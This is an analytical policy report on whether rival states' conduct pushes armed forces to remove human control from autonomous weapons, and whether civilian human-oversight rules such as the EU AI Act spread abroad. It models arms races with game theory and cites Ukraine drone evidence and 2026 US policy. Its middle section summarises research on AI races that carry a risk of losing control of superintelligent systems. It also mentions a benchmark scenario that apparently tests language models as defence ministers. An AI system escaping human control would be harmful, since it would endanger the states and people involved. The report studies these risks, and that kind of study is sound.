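States can end up in a race even when all of them would prefer mutual restraint. Jervis traces much of this to the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make others less safe. Britain, for instance, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies.

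A drone that needs no radio link can also serve either defence or attack. A state may remove the operator because it expects the enemy to jam the signal, and may only want to hold its own border. The enemy sees a weapon that could cross the border and pick its own targets. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, an article on Jervis's theory, the severity of the problem depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether others can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Autonomous drones make it hard to tell, since the same munition can defend a trench or attack a town.

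In the assurance game above, a state keeps the human as long as it thinks the chance that its rival does so is above one half. Suppose its estimate starts at 60%, so that keeping the human has an expected payoff of −2.0 and removing the human has −2.2. Then its intelligence service reports that the rival has tested a drone without an abort link. The test was an experiment and the rival's army still requires an operator, but the state lowers its estimate to 40%. The expected payoffs are now −3.0 for keeping and −2.8 for removing, so it removes the human. The rival notices and does the same, because it would rather lose 4 than 5, and the state concludes that its suspicion was right. Both would still prefer to go back, but a state that restored the human first would lose 5 instead of 4 until the other followed.

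Leaders make this worse when they assume that everyone can see their good intentions. Jervis recounts that in 1949 the American secretary of state Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty. A leader who reasons this way will treat a rival's alarm as proof that the rival is planning aggression.

Planners may also leave out the cooperative outcome when they compare options. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built, only Russia built, or both did, and recommended building. It left out the possibility that neither would build. A staff paper on autonomous weapons would reach its conclusion in the same way if it compared only the outcomes in which one side, the other, or both remove the human, and omitted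 the one in which both keep the human.

Mistaking an ambitious rival for a frightened one can do more harm than the reverse. British leaders who blamed misunderstandings for the First World War treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a nervous but satisfied Germany, but it helped bring on the Second World War. A government that explains every hostile act by fear will keep its oversight rule for too long against a rival that simply wants to win.

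### What models of AI races assume

Most published models concern a race to artificial general intelligence, which would match human abilities, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Their logic is useful here, but their numbers were not meant for weapons.

Some analyses, such as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), assume a prisoner's dilemma from the start. The paper defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient. A country that pauses for safety while its rival continues therefore always loses. But the formula has no term for accidents. In the terms of the weapons game, *c* is zero, so *g* must exceed it. Under the formula, a race leaves both countries less secure only if the coefficient is above 1, meaning that a rival's progress reduces a country's security by more than equal progress of its own increases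 it. With a lower coefficient, racing makes both countries more secure, and any harm must come from the safety risks that the formula omits.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models choose in risky situations, gives autonomous weapons the same label. In one scenario, the model plays the defence minister of a mid-sized state and must choose whether to limit the state's autonomous weapons or accelerate. The payoffs were written for the test, so the scenario is not evidence about real ministries.

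Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute the label in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their view, if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it also raises the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the system, so states that want to survive should prefer joint restraint. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter a player from racing, because one player's waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely.

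The weapons game shows how both could be right. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma above, removal by one side or both creates the same risk of war, which lowers each side's payoff by 10. A state that removes the human alone now gets −9 instead of +1, so it no longer wants to move first. But if its rival has already removed the human, the state gets −15 by holding back and −14 by following, because the extra loss of 10 is the same either way. The shared risk of catastrophe therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a state that expects its rival to remove the human will still remove its own.

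Accidents that harm only the state that causes them have a stronger effect. If the risk of a state's drones killing its own soldiers adds 2 to both *c* and *m*, removal becomes the worse choice for that state whatever its rival does. Governments therefore have more reason to keep a rule on their own when unsupervised weapons mainly endanger the state that uses them than when the danger is mostly shared.

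*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a lagging one, each of which either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses. Both pause if both are afraid enough of losing control. If they are less afraid, the result can be a race or a game of trust. In another possible result, which the paper calls subversion, the leader pauses because it is ahead and fears disaster, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to catch up. The weapons game gives the same result if the leader has the payoffs of a state that is better off with restraint anyway and the laggard has a *g* of 4. The leader then keeps a human in the loop, and the laggard never joins it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

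Roussel and colleagues also cite an older model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which racers who know too much about each other's progress take less care over safety. For a human-oversight rule, this suggests that inspectors should reveal whether a human makes the decision, but as little as possible about how well the weapon performs.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models when one of two blocs would cheat on an agreement that tamper-resistant devices on AI chips would help to enforce. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, it is stable as long as the value of winning a race, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the cheater's chance of winning, stays below 1. If victory is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a bloc would cheat only if it thought it had at least a 74% chance of winning. Fast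 detection keeps a cheater's chance close to one half, because the other bloc can respond before the cheater builds a lead.

Aarne and Petrie say that even a bloc with an 80% chance of winning might join under plausible values, but their illustrative values give 1.08, which is slightly too high for it to join. A 20% risk of catastrophe would lower the figure to 0.96, which is low enough. Otherwise, they suggest, the weaker bloc would have to offer concessions. They also treat defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, and they admit this can understate the temptation to cheat.

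### Many states and one large absentee

Schelling's analysis shows that two different numbers matter for a treaty with many potential members. Suppose 101 states face the payoffs of the assurance game, and each state's result depends on the share of the other 100 that keep human oversight. If no state keeps it, each gets −4. A state that keeps it gets −5 if it is alone, plus 0.05 for every other state that does the same, so it gets −4 again when 20 others keep it. With more than 20 others, the states that keep oversight are better off than if no state did, even if nobody else joins them.

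A single state can still do better by staying out. With 30 others in the group, a member gets −3.5 and an outsider gets −3.1. A state does better inside than outside only when more than 50 others keep human oversight. This is the threshold that matters for a treaty that cannot punish anyone, because members are tempted to leave below it and the remaining states join voluntarily above it.

In a prisoner's dilemma there is no such threshold. A group of more than 21 still gains by its restraint, but an outsider's payoff is always 1 higher than a member's, whatever the group's size. Once membership passes 80, the outsiders are better off than they would be under universal restraint, so they wouldn't join even as a bloc. Schelling notes that a coalition can in this sense be too large. Its members could threaten to disband unless the others joined, but disbanding would hurt the members themselves.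 In a game of chicken, membership stops growing at about half of the states, because each state prefers to be in the smaller group.

So far every state has counted equally, but some have much stronger armies than others. Schelling allows for this by treating an actor with twice the influence as two actors. Suppose a government weighs other countries by the threat that their unsupervised weapons would pose, giving 1 to each of 120 small countries and 150 to one large rival. If all the small countries join and the rival doesn't, the members make up 44% of the total weight, which is short of the half that the assurance game requires. The rival alone would make up 56%, which is enough.

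How much a country's absence matters depends on which state is deciding whether to join. Russia's arsenal must dominate any calculation Ukraine makes, while a state with no hostile neighbour could join without much thought. This is one reason to be careful with the 163 votes for the resolution of October 2026, since a long list of members reassures a threatened state only if it includes the countries that threaten it.

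Whether one country's absence undoes the rule also depends on what the rule is for. Schelling observes that if enough whalers hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers can gain by their restraint, so the number who stay outside matters. If the same whalers want to build a lighthouse, they need only enough contributors to cover its cost, however many others use the light for free. A human-oversight rule meant to prevent an arms race resembles the whaling quota. One meant to spread safer designs and reduce accidents among its members is closer to the lighthouse, and a large country's absence harms it much less.

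### What the game leaves out

Different parts of a government can have different interests. An air force may want an autonomous weapon that the foreign ministry would trade away, and Jervis notes that pressure from a military-industrial complex can make arms seem valuable in themselves, which makes restraint harder. He also notes that leaders cannot bind their successors. A rival that trusts the present government completely may still prepare for the next one.

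An army can remove the human operator for attacks on radars and keep one for attacks in towns, so the choice is not all or nothing. The game also assumes that both sides are worse off when both remove the human. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms control rests on the idea that adversaries can both gain from an agreement. If a government thinks its forces would do better in a war without human supervision on either side, it has no reason to negotiate. Evidence from the battlefield is needed to show how much an army gains by removing the human.

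The law of war also limits the choice, and it does not depend on reciprocity, so an army may not attack civilians even if its enemy has done so. On the ICRC's reading, that law already forbids many autonomous weapons, however large *l* becomes.

Many supporters of a human-oversight rule also think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, and no less wrong when the enemy does it too. Adding this to the game as a higher penalty for removing human oversight would misdescribe their view, even though a large enough penalty would make restraint the best choice in every case.

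## Does a rival without the rule push armed forces to drop the human?

So far, a rival without the rule has given armed forces a reason to prepare for weapons that need no operator, but rarely the main one. American planners mention their adversaries' progress in AI alongside the speed of war and the price of weapons, and in Ukraine much of the pressure comes from jamming. Most of this pressure would remain even if the rival adopted a strict human-oversight rule.

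### What jamming adds to the case

An ordinary attack drone needs a continuous link to its operator, who uses the link to steer, find the target and order the strike. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in their CSIS study, call this dependence the critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Electronic warfare, hills or distance can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, so an army without these links loses much of its firepower.

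An army whose drones lose their link to the operator can respond in two ways. It can give the drone guidance for the last stretch of flight, so that the operator picks a vehicle while she still has a picture and the drone homes in by itself after the link fails. This keeps her in the loop. Or it can remove her from the loop by letting the drone search for a target and choose one itself.

Ukrainian units already routinely use the more limited aids, including navigation assistance and target-recognition software. Bondar and Mande do not report how much these aids raise drones' hit rates, and they complain of "marketing noise" around autonomy, which is a reason to treat manufacturers' figures with caution. Even an accurate hit rate could mislead, because it can combine the gain from better guidance with the gain from removing the operator.

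Suppose an army launches 100 drones. A drone hits its target if the operator or its own software is still guiding it at the end of its flight, and misses otherwise. The numbers are invented.

| Of 100 drones | Short-range jammer | Long-range jammer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the link to the end | 30 | 30 |
| Lose it after the operator has chosen a target | 50 | 10 |
| Lose it before she can choose | 20 | 60 |
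| Hits under remote control alone | 30 | 30 |
| Hits with guidance in the last stretch | 80 | 40 |
| Hits if the drone can also choose the target | 100 | 100 |

Against the short-range jammer, a fully autonomous drone raises the hits from 30 to 100, but an operator could have chosen 80 of those 100 targets herself. Against the long-range jammer she could have chosen only 40, so the case for autonomy is much stronger. The bottom row overstates the benefit of autonomy because it assumes the drone never picks the wrong target. The military gain from removing the operator depends heavily on how far from the target the enemy can break the link. An army can reduce that gain by protecting the link, for example with a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits where the drone can fly.

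No army seems to have removed the human completely yet. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with its V2U, which it develops without the ethical or regulatory limits that Western countries observe. Later in the study, though, they urge the United States to start experimenting because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The two statements are compatible only if "fielding" includes trying out a weapon that doesn't yet do everything its makers want. Their recommendation relies on the second statement, but the more cautious first statement fits their own account of how strikes work.

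### Seconds in air defence, people in a swarm

Speed is a better reason to remove the human when the target is a missile. If a missile travelling at 300 metres per second appears 15 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 50 seconds to detect it, decide and shoot it down. A sailor who needs 20 seconds to decide can approve fire against one missile, but not against eight that arrive together. The risk of hitting something else is small over open sea, because little else there flies like a missile.

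A force can require human approval in some situations and not in others. According to SlashGear's *Mixing AI And The Military Can Be Dangerous*, the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, has modes that indicate a target and wait for authorization, as well as automatic modes that a crew can enable. The need for automatic modes does not depend on the rival's rules, because an incoming missile is just as fast if a human approved its launch.

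Cheap drones are slower than missiles, so defenders have longer to consider each one, but there are far more of them to consider. By CSIS's count, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or nearly 24 drones for every missile.

The attacker has a shortage of people too. CSIS counts three to six people per drone in Ukraine, so fifty drones would need 150 to 300. Suppose software flew all fifty and found the targets, and humans only approved them, taking 20 seconds for each. One person could handle all fifty in about 17 minutes if the requests were spread out, and nine people could if the requests all came within two minutes. Nearly all of the reduction in staff comes from automating the flying and searching, and very little from removing human approval.

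This estimate may be too favorable to human control, because twenty seconds may be too short to make a good decision from a blurred image. The drones also need a link to send their images, and that link can be jammed. Bondar and Mande predict that operators will be unable to keep up with the data and the pace of decisions in future wars. They may be right, but they do not measure the point at which people fall behind.

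### What a mistake costs

Misidentification is the most obvious drawback of removing the operator, and how often it happens depends on where the weapon is used as well as on how good the software is. Suppose a drone's software recognises 95% of enemy tanks and mistakes 2% of other vehicles for tanks. In a valley with 10 tanks and 200 tractors, cars and lorries, it would select about 9.5 tanks and 4 other vehicles, so about 30% of its attacks would be mistakes. If eight of the tanks left, it would select about 2 tanks and 4 other vehicles, so about two-thirds of its attacks would be mistakes even though the software was just as accurate.

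An operator who checked each selection and rejected three of the four false ones would cut the mistakes in the first case to about a tenth of all attacks. She becomes more useful as enemy numbers fall or civilians return, conditions a manufacturer's test range may not reproduce.

The same logic applies to friendly fire, which is harder to avoid in Ukraine because both armies use Soviet-designed tanks. A drone that identifies targets by shape cannot tell which side a tank belongs to. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, helps distinguish friendly units from hostile ones, but the jamming that makes autonomy attractive also cuts the drone off from Delta's updates, which it needs to operate safely.

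People make terrible targeting errors as well. The Pentagon is investigating a strike on an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children, according to the Bloomberg report on NDTV. The report does not attribute the strike to AI, so it isn't evidence against autonomous weapons. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help prevent errors, for example by checking a target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a human to review. That would be an argument for giving human operators more AI tools, but it doesn't support removing the operators.

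Unintended escalation is harder to estimate. If two navies faced each other in a disputed strait, an unmanned boat could mistake a warning shot for an attack and return fire, and the other navy could not tell whether an admiral had ordered it. This risk hardly arises in Ukraine, because the two sides are already fighting a full-scale war. The United States and China are not at war, and such a mistake could start one. Planners who apply estimates of the benefits from Ukraine to the Pacific should therefore add a risk that the Ukrainian evidence cannot reveal.

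### Washington's steps in 2026

The Pentagon took several steps towards autonomy in 2026, although none of the published ones orders commanders to remove the human. In the first, on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March. A supplier's refusal can work like a small human-oversight rule, and in this case the supplier's own government pressed it to give way.

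In April, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it. A new chapter on the future contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require the forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

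The word "may" matters, as does the chapter's focus on what the forces might do later. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. It says that AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. A commander who wanted to know whether he could use a completely autonomous weapon today would still have to consult Directive 3000.09.

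President Trump ordered a rewrite of that directive on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews afterwards. As of early December, no new text appears to be public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the rewrite without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a replacement takes effect, the 2023 version remains the policy, including its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

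The clearest official statement that a rival lacks the rule is in the memorandum, which accuses competitors of using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". But the accusation is part of a complaint that bureaucracy under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while others moved ahead. The memorandum's stated reason for frequently reviewing the directive is the rapid development of AI systems.

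The memorandum also limits what the Pentagon may write. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. A soldier who watches a drone and can call it off would probably satisfy this definition, so it allows a human on the loop and does not require a human in the loop. It is less clear whether the definition would allow a drone with no communications link, because nobody could monitor or correct the drone in flight.

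Asked about the targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The Phalanx gun seems to do that in an automatic mode, so the statement is true only if older automated defences do not count as AI. The statement may well be accurate for current attack drones, but it does not rule out any of the systems envisaged in the doctrine's new chapter.

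### A command for autonomous warfare

Funding and organisation for autonomous warfare have moved faster than the rules. On 29 April, Hegseth told a House committee that the Pentagon would create a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would sit below an existing combatant command, DefenseScoop reported. The 2027 budget request sought about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's office for such weapons, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts.

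By September the plan had grown, and Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with some of the powers of a military service (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is to prepare it by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the team's memo of 30 November, which sets a 7 January deadline for sending Trump a nominee for commander. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not arrive.

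A command for unmanned weapons can still leave decisions to humans, since a soldier can approve every strike remotely. But the way the Pentagon plans to choose weapons could favour systems that can operate without that soldier. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance" are to determine which ones it buys in quantity, according to a letter by the project's leaders in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. If two drones compete under heavy jamming and only one can find a target without its operator, that one will probably win. Many such purchases could give the Pentagon a largely autonomous force without any official having decided to remove the human.

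The directive's senior review is supposed to catch such weapons before they are developed and fielded. But in March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Either the services had not wanted such weapons, or the exemptions covered the ones they had. Officials gave less information after the 2023 revision, so it is hard to know how many weapons the review has stopped or changed. *Notification of Waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision in AGORA's collection of legislative texts, would at least require the defense secretary to give notice when the department waives the review.

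### Congress draws a different lesson

Members of Congress are aware of the same rivals and have proposed writing human responsibility into law. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills in June. The first would require the Pentagon to develop, test and use autonomous weapons in ways that preserve meaningful human judgment and accountability, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*. The second, introduced with Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills soldiers need.

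Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had adopted Kelly's measure. According to Liang, most of the text follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts of Kelly's added. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text into the draft defence bill.

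The draft would bar the armed forces from using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the text quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The draft goes beyond the directive by explaining what human judgment requires in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would need fail-safes for manual control and records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon's test office would check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Machines could not decide to launch nuclear weapons.

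This is still the directive's standard, and the same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The senators could support both because their rule permits autonomous weapons that a human can stop. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill goes further and would forbid the department to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorization. She argues for it in CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI* while saying that "we must win the AI race against China". A House bill from July, which has one Republican among its three sponsors, would also leave the final decision on lethal force to people, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

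In July, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. Even so, the bills count against the view that competition with China automatically weakens oversight. Slotkin accepts that there is a race and concludes that the Pentagon needs firmer limits.

### Britain and China

The evidence on Britain is thin. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian item about the American doctrine, includes one line on a Financial Times report that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. The line gives neither the government's reasons nor the degree of human supervision. Fear of Russia, imitation of the United States or a wish to save money could each explain such a decision, so the line does not show that a rival's conduct changed British policy.

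The procurement requests that Georgetown researchers reviewed describe what China's army wants its weapons to do, but such requests seldom explain which foreign policy made a weapon necessary. The requests date from 2022 onwards, when the United States already had a written policy on human judgment. That policy did not persuade China to hold back, but it also allowed autonomous weapons, so China's programmes do not show how China would have responded to an American ban on them.

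Chinese planners could now use the American military's own reasoning to argue for complete autonomy. American doctrine treats adversaries' advances as a possible reason for it, and the Pentagon has asked for $54 billion to build unmanned forces. If Chinese planners made that argument, each side would be citing the other's preparations to justify its own, even if both had begun for other reasons.

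### Would they have got there anyway?

Armed forces have several reasons to remove the human that would hold even if a rival kept one. An army facing jamming would still want to do so, because an enemy that uses human operators for all its drones can jam just as well. So would a ship's crew under missile attack, or an army short of people or money. The rival's lack of a rule is itself the threat only when two forces are competing to decide faster and the rival has stopped waiting for human approval.

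American documents and speeches mostly give reasons of the first kind:

| Document or speech | What it says about rivals | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Directive update, January 2023 | "Changes in the security environment" | New technology, the department's structure, a ten-year deadline |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Adversaries' advances in AI | Speed of future warfare |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Competitors neglect human oversight | Protecting troops, precision, less bureaucracy |
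| Hegseth's speech, September 2026 | Lessons from the war in Ukraine | Cheap computing and manufacturing, faster adaptation |
| Project Agincourt memo, November 2026 | No rival named in the mission | Scale and cost |

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) gives reasons for the 2023 update, and Michael Horowitz told reporters that the timing was due to the department's own bureaucratic deadlines, according to Breaking Defense. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports Hegseth's remarks about cheap computing. Only the June memorandum says that rivals lack human oversight, but it promises to accelerate "responsibly" and does not say that the United States should give up its own oversight in response.

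The table probably understates the rival's role, for two reasons. The "speed of future warfare" in the doctrine may increase partly because adversaries automate. And some documents don't name the rival because every reader knows who it is. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, place the June memorandum within a wider agenda of keeping technological dominance over China. The Project Agincourt letter gives the Pacific and Europe as examples of theatres that need different weapons, and the United States would be unlikely to ask for $54 billion if it had no powerful rivals in either.

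But a rival's strength and its lack of a human-oversight rule are separate causes. If China signed a strict human-oversight treaty and kept all its ships and missiles, the Pentagon would still want large numbers of cheap drones that survive jamming. It would lose only the argument that Chinese machines might decide faster than American officers.

American forces have also adopted AI or autonomy when no such rival was involved. They used the Maven targeting software in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, according to Just Security. In April 2026, US Southern Command announced an autonomous warfare unit separate from the planned four-star command, according to Air University's *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). UAS Vision's *SOUTHCOM Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* lists disrupting cartels and responding to natural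 disasters among the unit's tasks. Neither case shows a machine choosing whom to kill, but both show that armed forces can adopt the technology for reasons of convenience and cost, without a race.

The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a direct test. Ukraine is fighting Russia, which votes against a treaty and develops the V2U drone without comparable limits, and Ukraine has more to lose than any other country in the debate. If facing a rival without the rule were enough to make armed forces drop the human, Ukraine should have been the first to do so. But in the typical Ukrainian strike that CSIS describes, a commander still makes the decision to engage, and the same is true of the typical Russian strike, even though Russia opposes new restrictions.

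Both armies may be keeping human operators out of need rather than restraint, if nobody can yet build a drone that reliably does the whole job. If the software improves and jamming reaches further, they will have to choose whether to keep the human, and their choice will be better evidence than anything available today. For now, jamming, speed and cost explain more of the move towards autonomy than a rival's refusal of the rule does. That makes a human-oversight rule harder to protect just by persuading the rival to adopt it. An army that wants to remove the human to beat a jammer is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to cheat even with proof that the other is complying.

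## Do civilian human-oversight rules spread abroad or lose ground?

Civilian human-oversight rules have spread, but some have since lost ground. The European Union, China, Britain and California all have laws that protect people from certain decisions made by machines alone, but Britain has loosened its law and the EU has postponed its most detailed one. So far the rules have spread mainly through governments writing similar laws. Firms have less reason to extend human oversight to other countries voluntarily, because they can employ reviewers for customers in one market and not in others.

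### Delaware, California and Brussels

Regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules in response to other governments' rules, can push standards down or up. In the 1890s New Jersey attracted companies with permissive company law and low fees, and Delaware copied it. When Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened New Jersey's law in 1913, companies registered in Delaware instead, without moving their factories or customers. Scholars call this lowering of standards to attract business the Delaware effect, or a race to the bottom.

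In the California effect, by contrast, strict standards spread from one place to others. The political scientist David Vogel named it after California because other states later adopted its strict environmental standards, such as its limits on car exhaust. A carmaker that has already paid to build cleaner cars for California has little to lose if other states demand them too. It may even want them to, since its competitors would then bear the same costs.

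In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar effect, the Brussels effect. Firms may sell products that comply with EU law in countries where no law requires it (the de facto effect), or other governments may copy the EU's law (the de jure effect).

Whether oversight rules spread or lose ground depends partly on what the law applies to. Delaware's company law applies to companies registered there, so a company can escape another state's company law by registering in Delaware. Most civilian oversight rules apply instead to whatever a firm sells or does in the lawmaker's territory. A lender that moves its head office from Paris to Singapore must still obey EU law when it assesses the credit of a customer in Lyon.

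### Five conditions and one weak link

Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect: the market is large, its regulators can enforce the rules, the rules are stricter than those elsewhere, the regulated activity is hard to move, and the product is too costly to split into two versions. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) adapted these conditions to the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. Their study is a forecast, but it is detailed enough to show where human oversight does and does not meet the conditions.

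The EU accounted for an estimated 5 to 20% of worldwide AI spending, and "high-risk" systems, the only ones that need human oversight under the AI Act, made up an estimated 5 to 15% of the EU market. The oversight rules would therefore cover 0.25 to 3% of world spending, which gives the EU little leverage over the whole industry, though these figures predate the boom in generative AI. The EU has more influence over particular products. Makers of medical devices, for instance, tend to sell one version worldwide and would be unlikely to leave the European market.

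Few other jurisdictions have rules as strict as the EU's, but enforcement is less certain. A firm that breaks the rules for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the European Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra people to enforce the Act. Siegmann and Anderljung also cite a 2021 finding by an Irish civil-liberties group that 98% of the major data-protection cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved.

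Most regulated uses of AI, such as loan decisions, are hard to move out of Europe because the consumers they serve won't leave. Factories are an exception. The Act covers machinery that contains AI but not the goods it makes, so a manufacturer could produce abroad and ship the goods to Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung think compliance costs are more likely to affect where firms build new factories than to make them move existing ones.

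Human oversight falls short on the last condition. Suppose a recruitment company's software ranks a million job applicants a year in the EU and four million elsewhere. A reviewer who costs €30 an hour spends three minutes on each applicant, which comes to €1.50. Review costs €1.5 million a year in the EU and would cost €7.5 million worldwide. If separating out the European applications costs €200,000 a year, the company saves €5.8 million a year by reviewing only those.

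Now suppose EU law also makes the company retrain its software on more representative data, at a cost of €5 million. The company can then use the new software everywhere at no extra cost, whereas maintaining the old version for other markets would cost money every year. It will probably sell the retrained software worldwide. These numbers are invented, but Siegmann and Anderljung reach a similar conclusion. They think the requirements on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and documentation are reasonably likely to spread, but that a firm might meet the requirement for sufficient human oversight through shallow changes in the EU alone.

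Other firms already divide their services in this way. Tesla restricted Autopilot in Europe through a software update, to comply with rules on driver assistance, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Human labour also cannot be copied cheaply, as software can. A 2021 estimate put Facebook's content moderators at 15,000 to 35,000, and Siegmann and Anderljung expect the number of moderators to grow almost in proportion to the number of users unless software can take over the work.

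Part of an oversight rule could still spread. A reviewer needs a screen that shows what the system is doing and a way to overrule it, and the developer may have to retrain the system to make its output easier to interpret. These are mostly one-off costs, so the developer may well include the same features in every copy. An employer in Texas could then buy software with an override button but not assign anyone to use it.

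### What the European overseer must be able to do

High-risk systems under the AI Act include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review (2026). The Act also covers AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it during use.

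If a bank uses such a system to score loan applicants, the officer who oversees it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults, such as poor results for applicants with short credit histories;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the score correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
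- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate" to the risks. Article 14 does not require the officer to approve each loan, so the bank could keep her on the loop, supervising a system that grants and refuses loans by itself. The article resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 in this respect, which also requires a design that allows people to exercise judgment. The AI Act goes further in Article 26, which requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

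The Act requires people to confirm a system's output before anyone acts on it for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm each match. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. But a close lookalike may fool them both, and a checker who follows her colleague adds no protection. A recital of the Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, who may already be inclined to trust it.

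EU or national law can also waive the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Public bodies in these areas have the most obvious use for such software, and their mistakes can get people detained.

### Foreign firms are inside, armies are outside

The Act covers foreign firms that put AI systems on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. It also covers providers and users abroad if the system's output is used in the EU. An American or Chinese company that sells hiring software to a bank in Dublin must therefore meet Article 14. The bank cannot avoid the Act by having a contractor in India run the software and send back a list of names.

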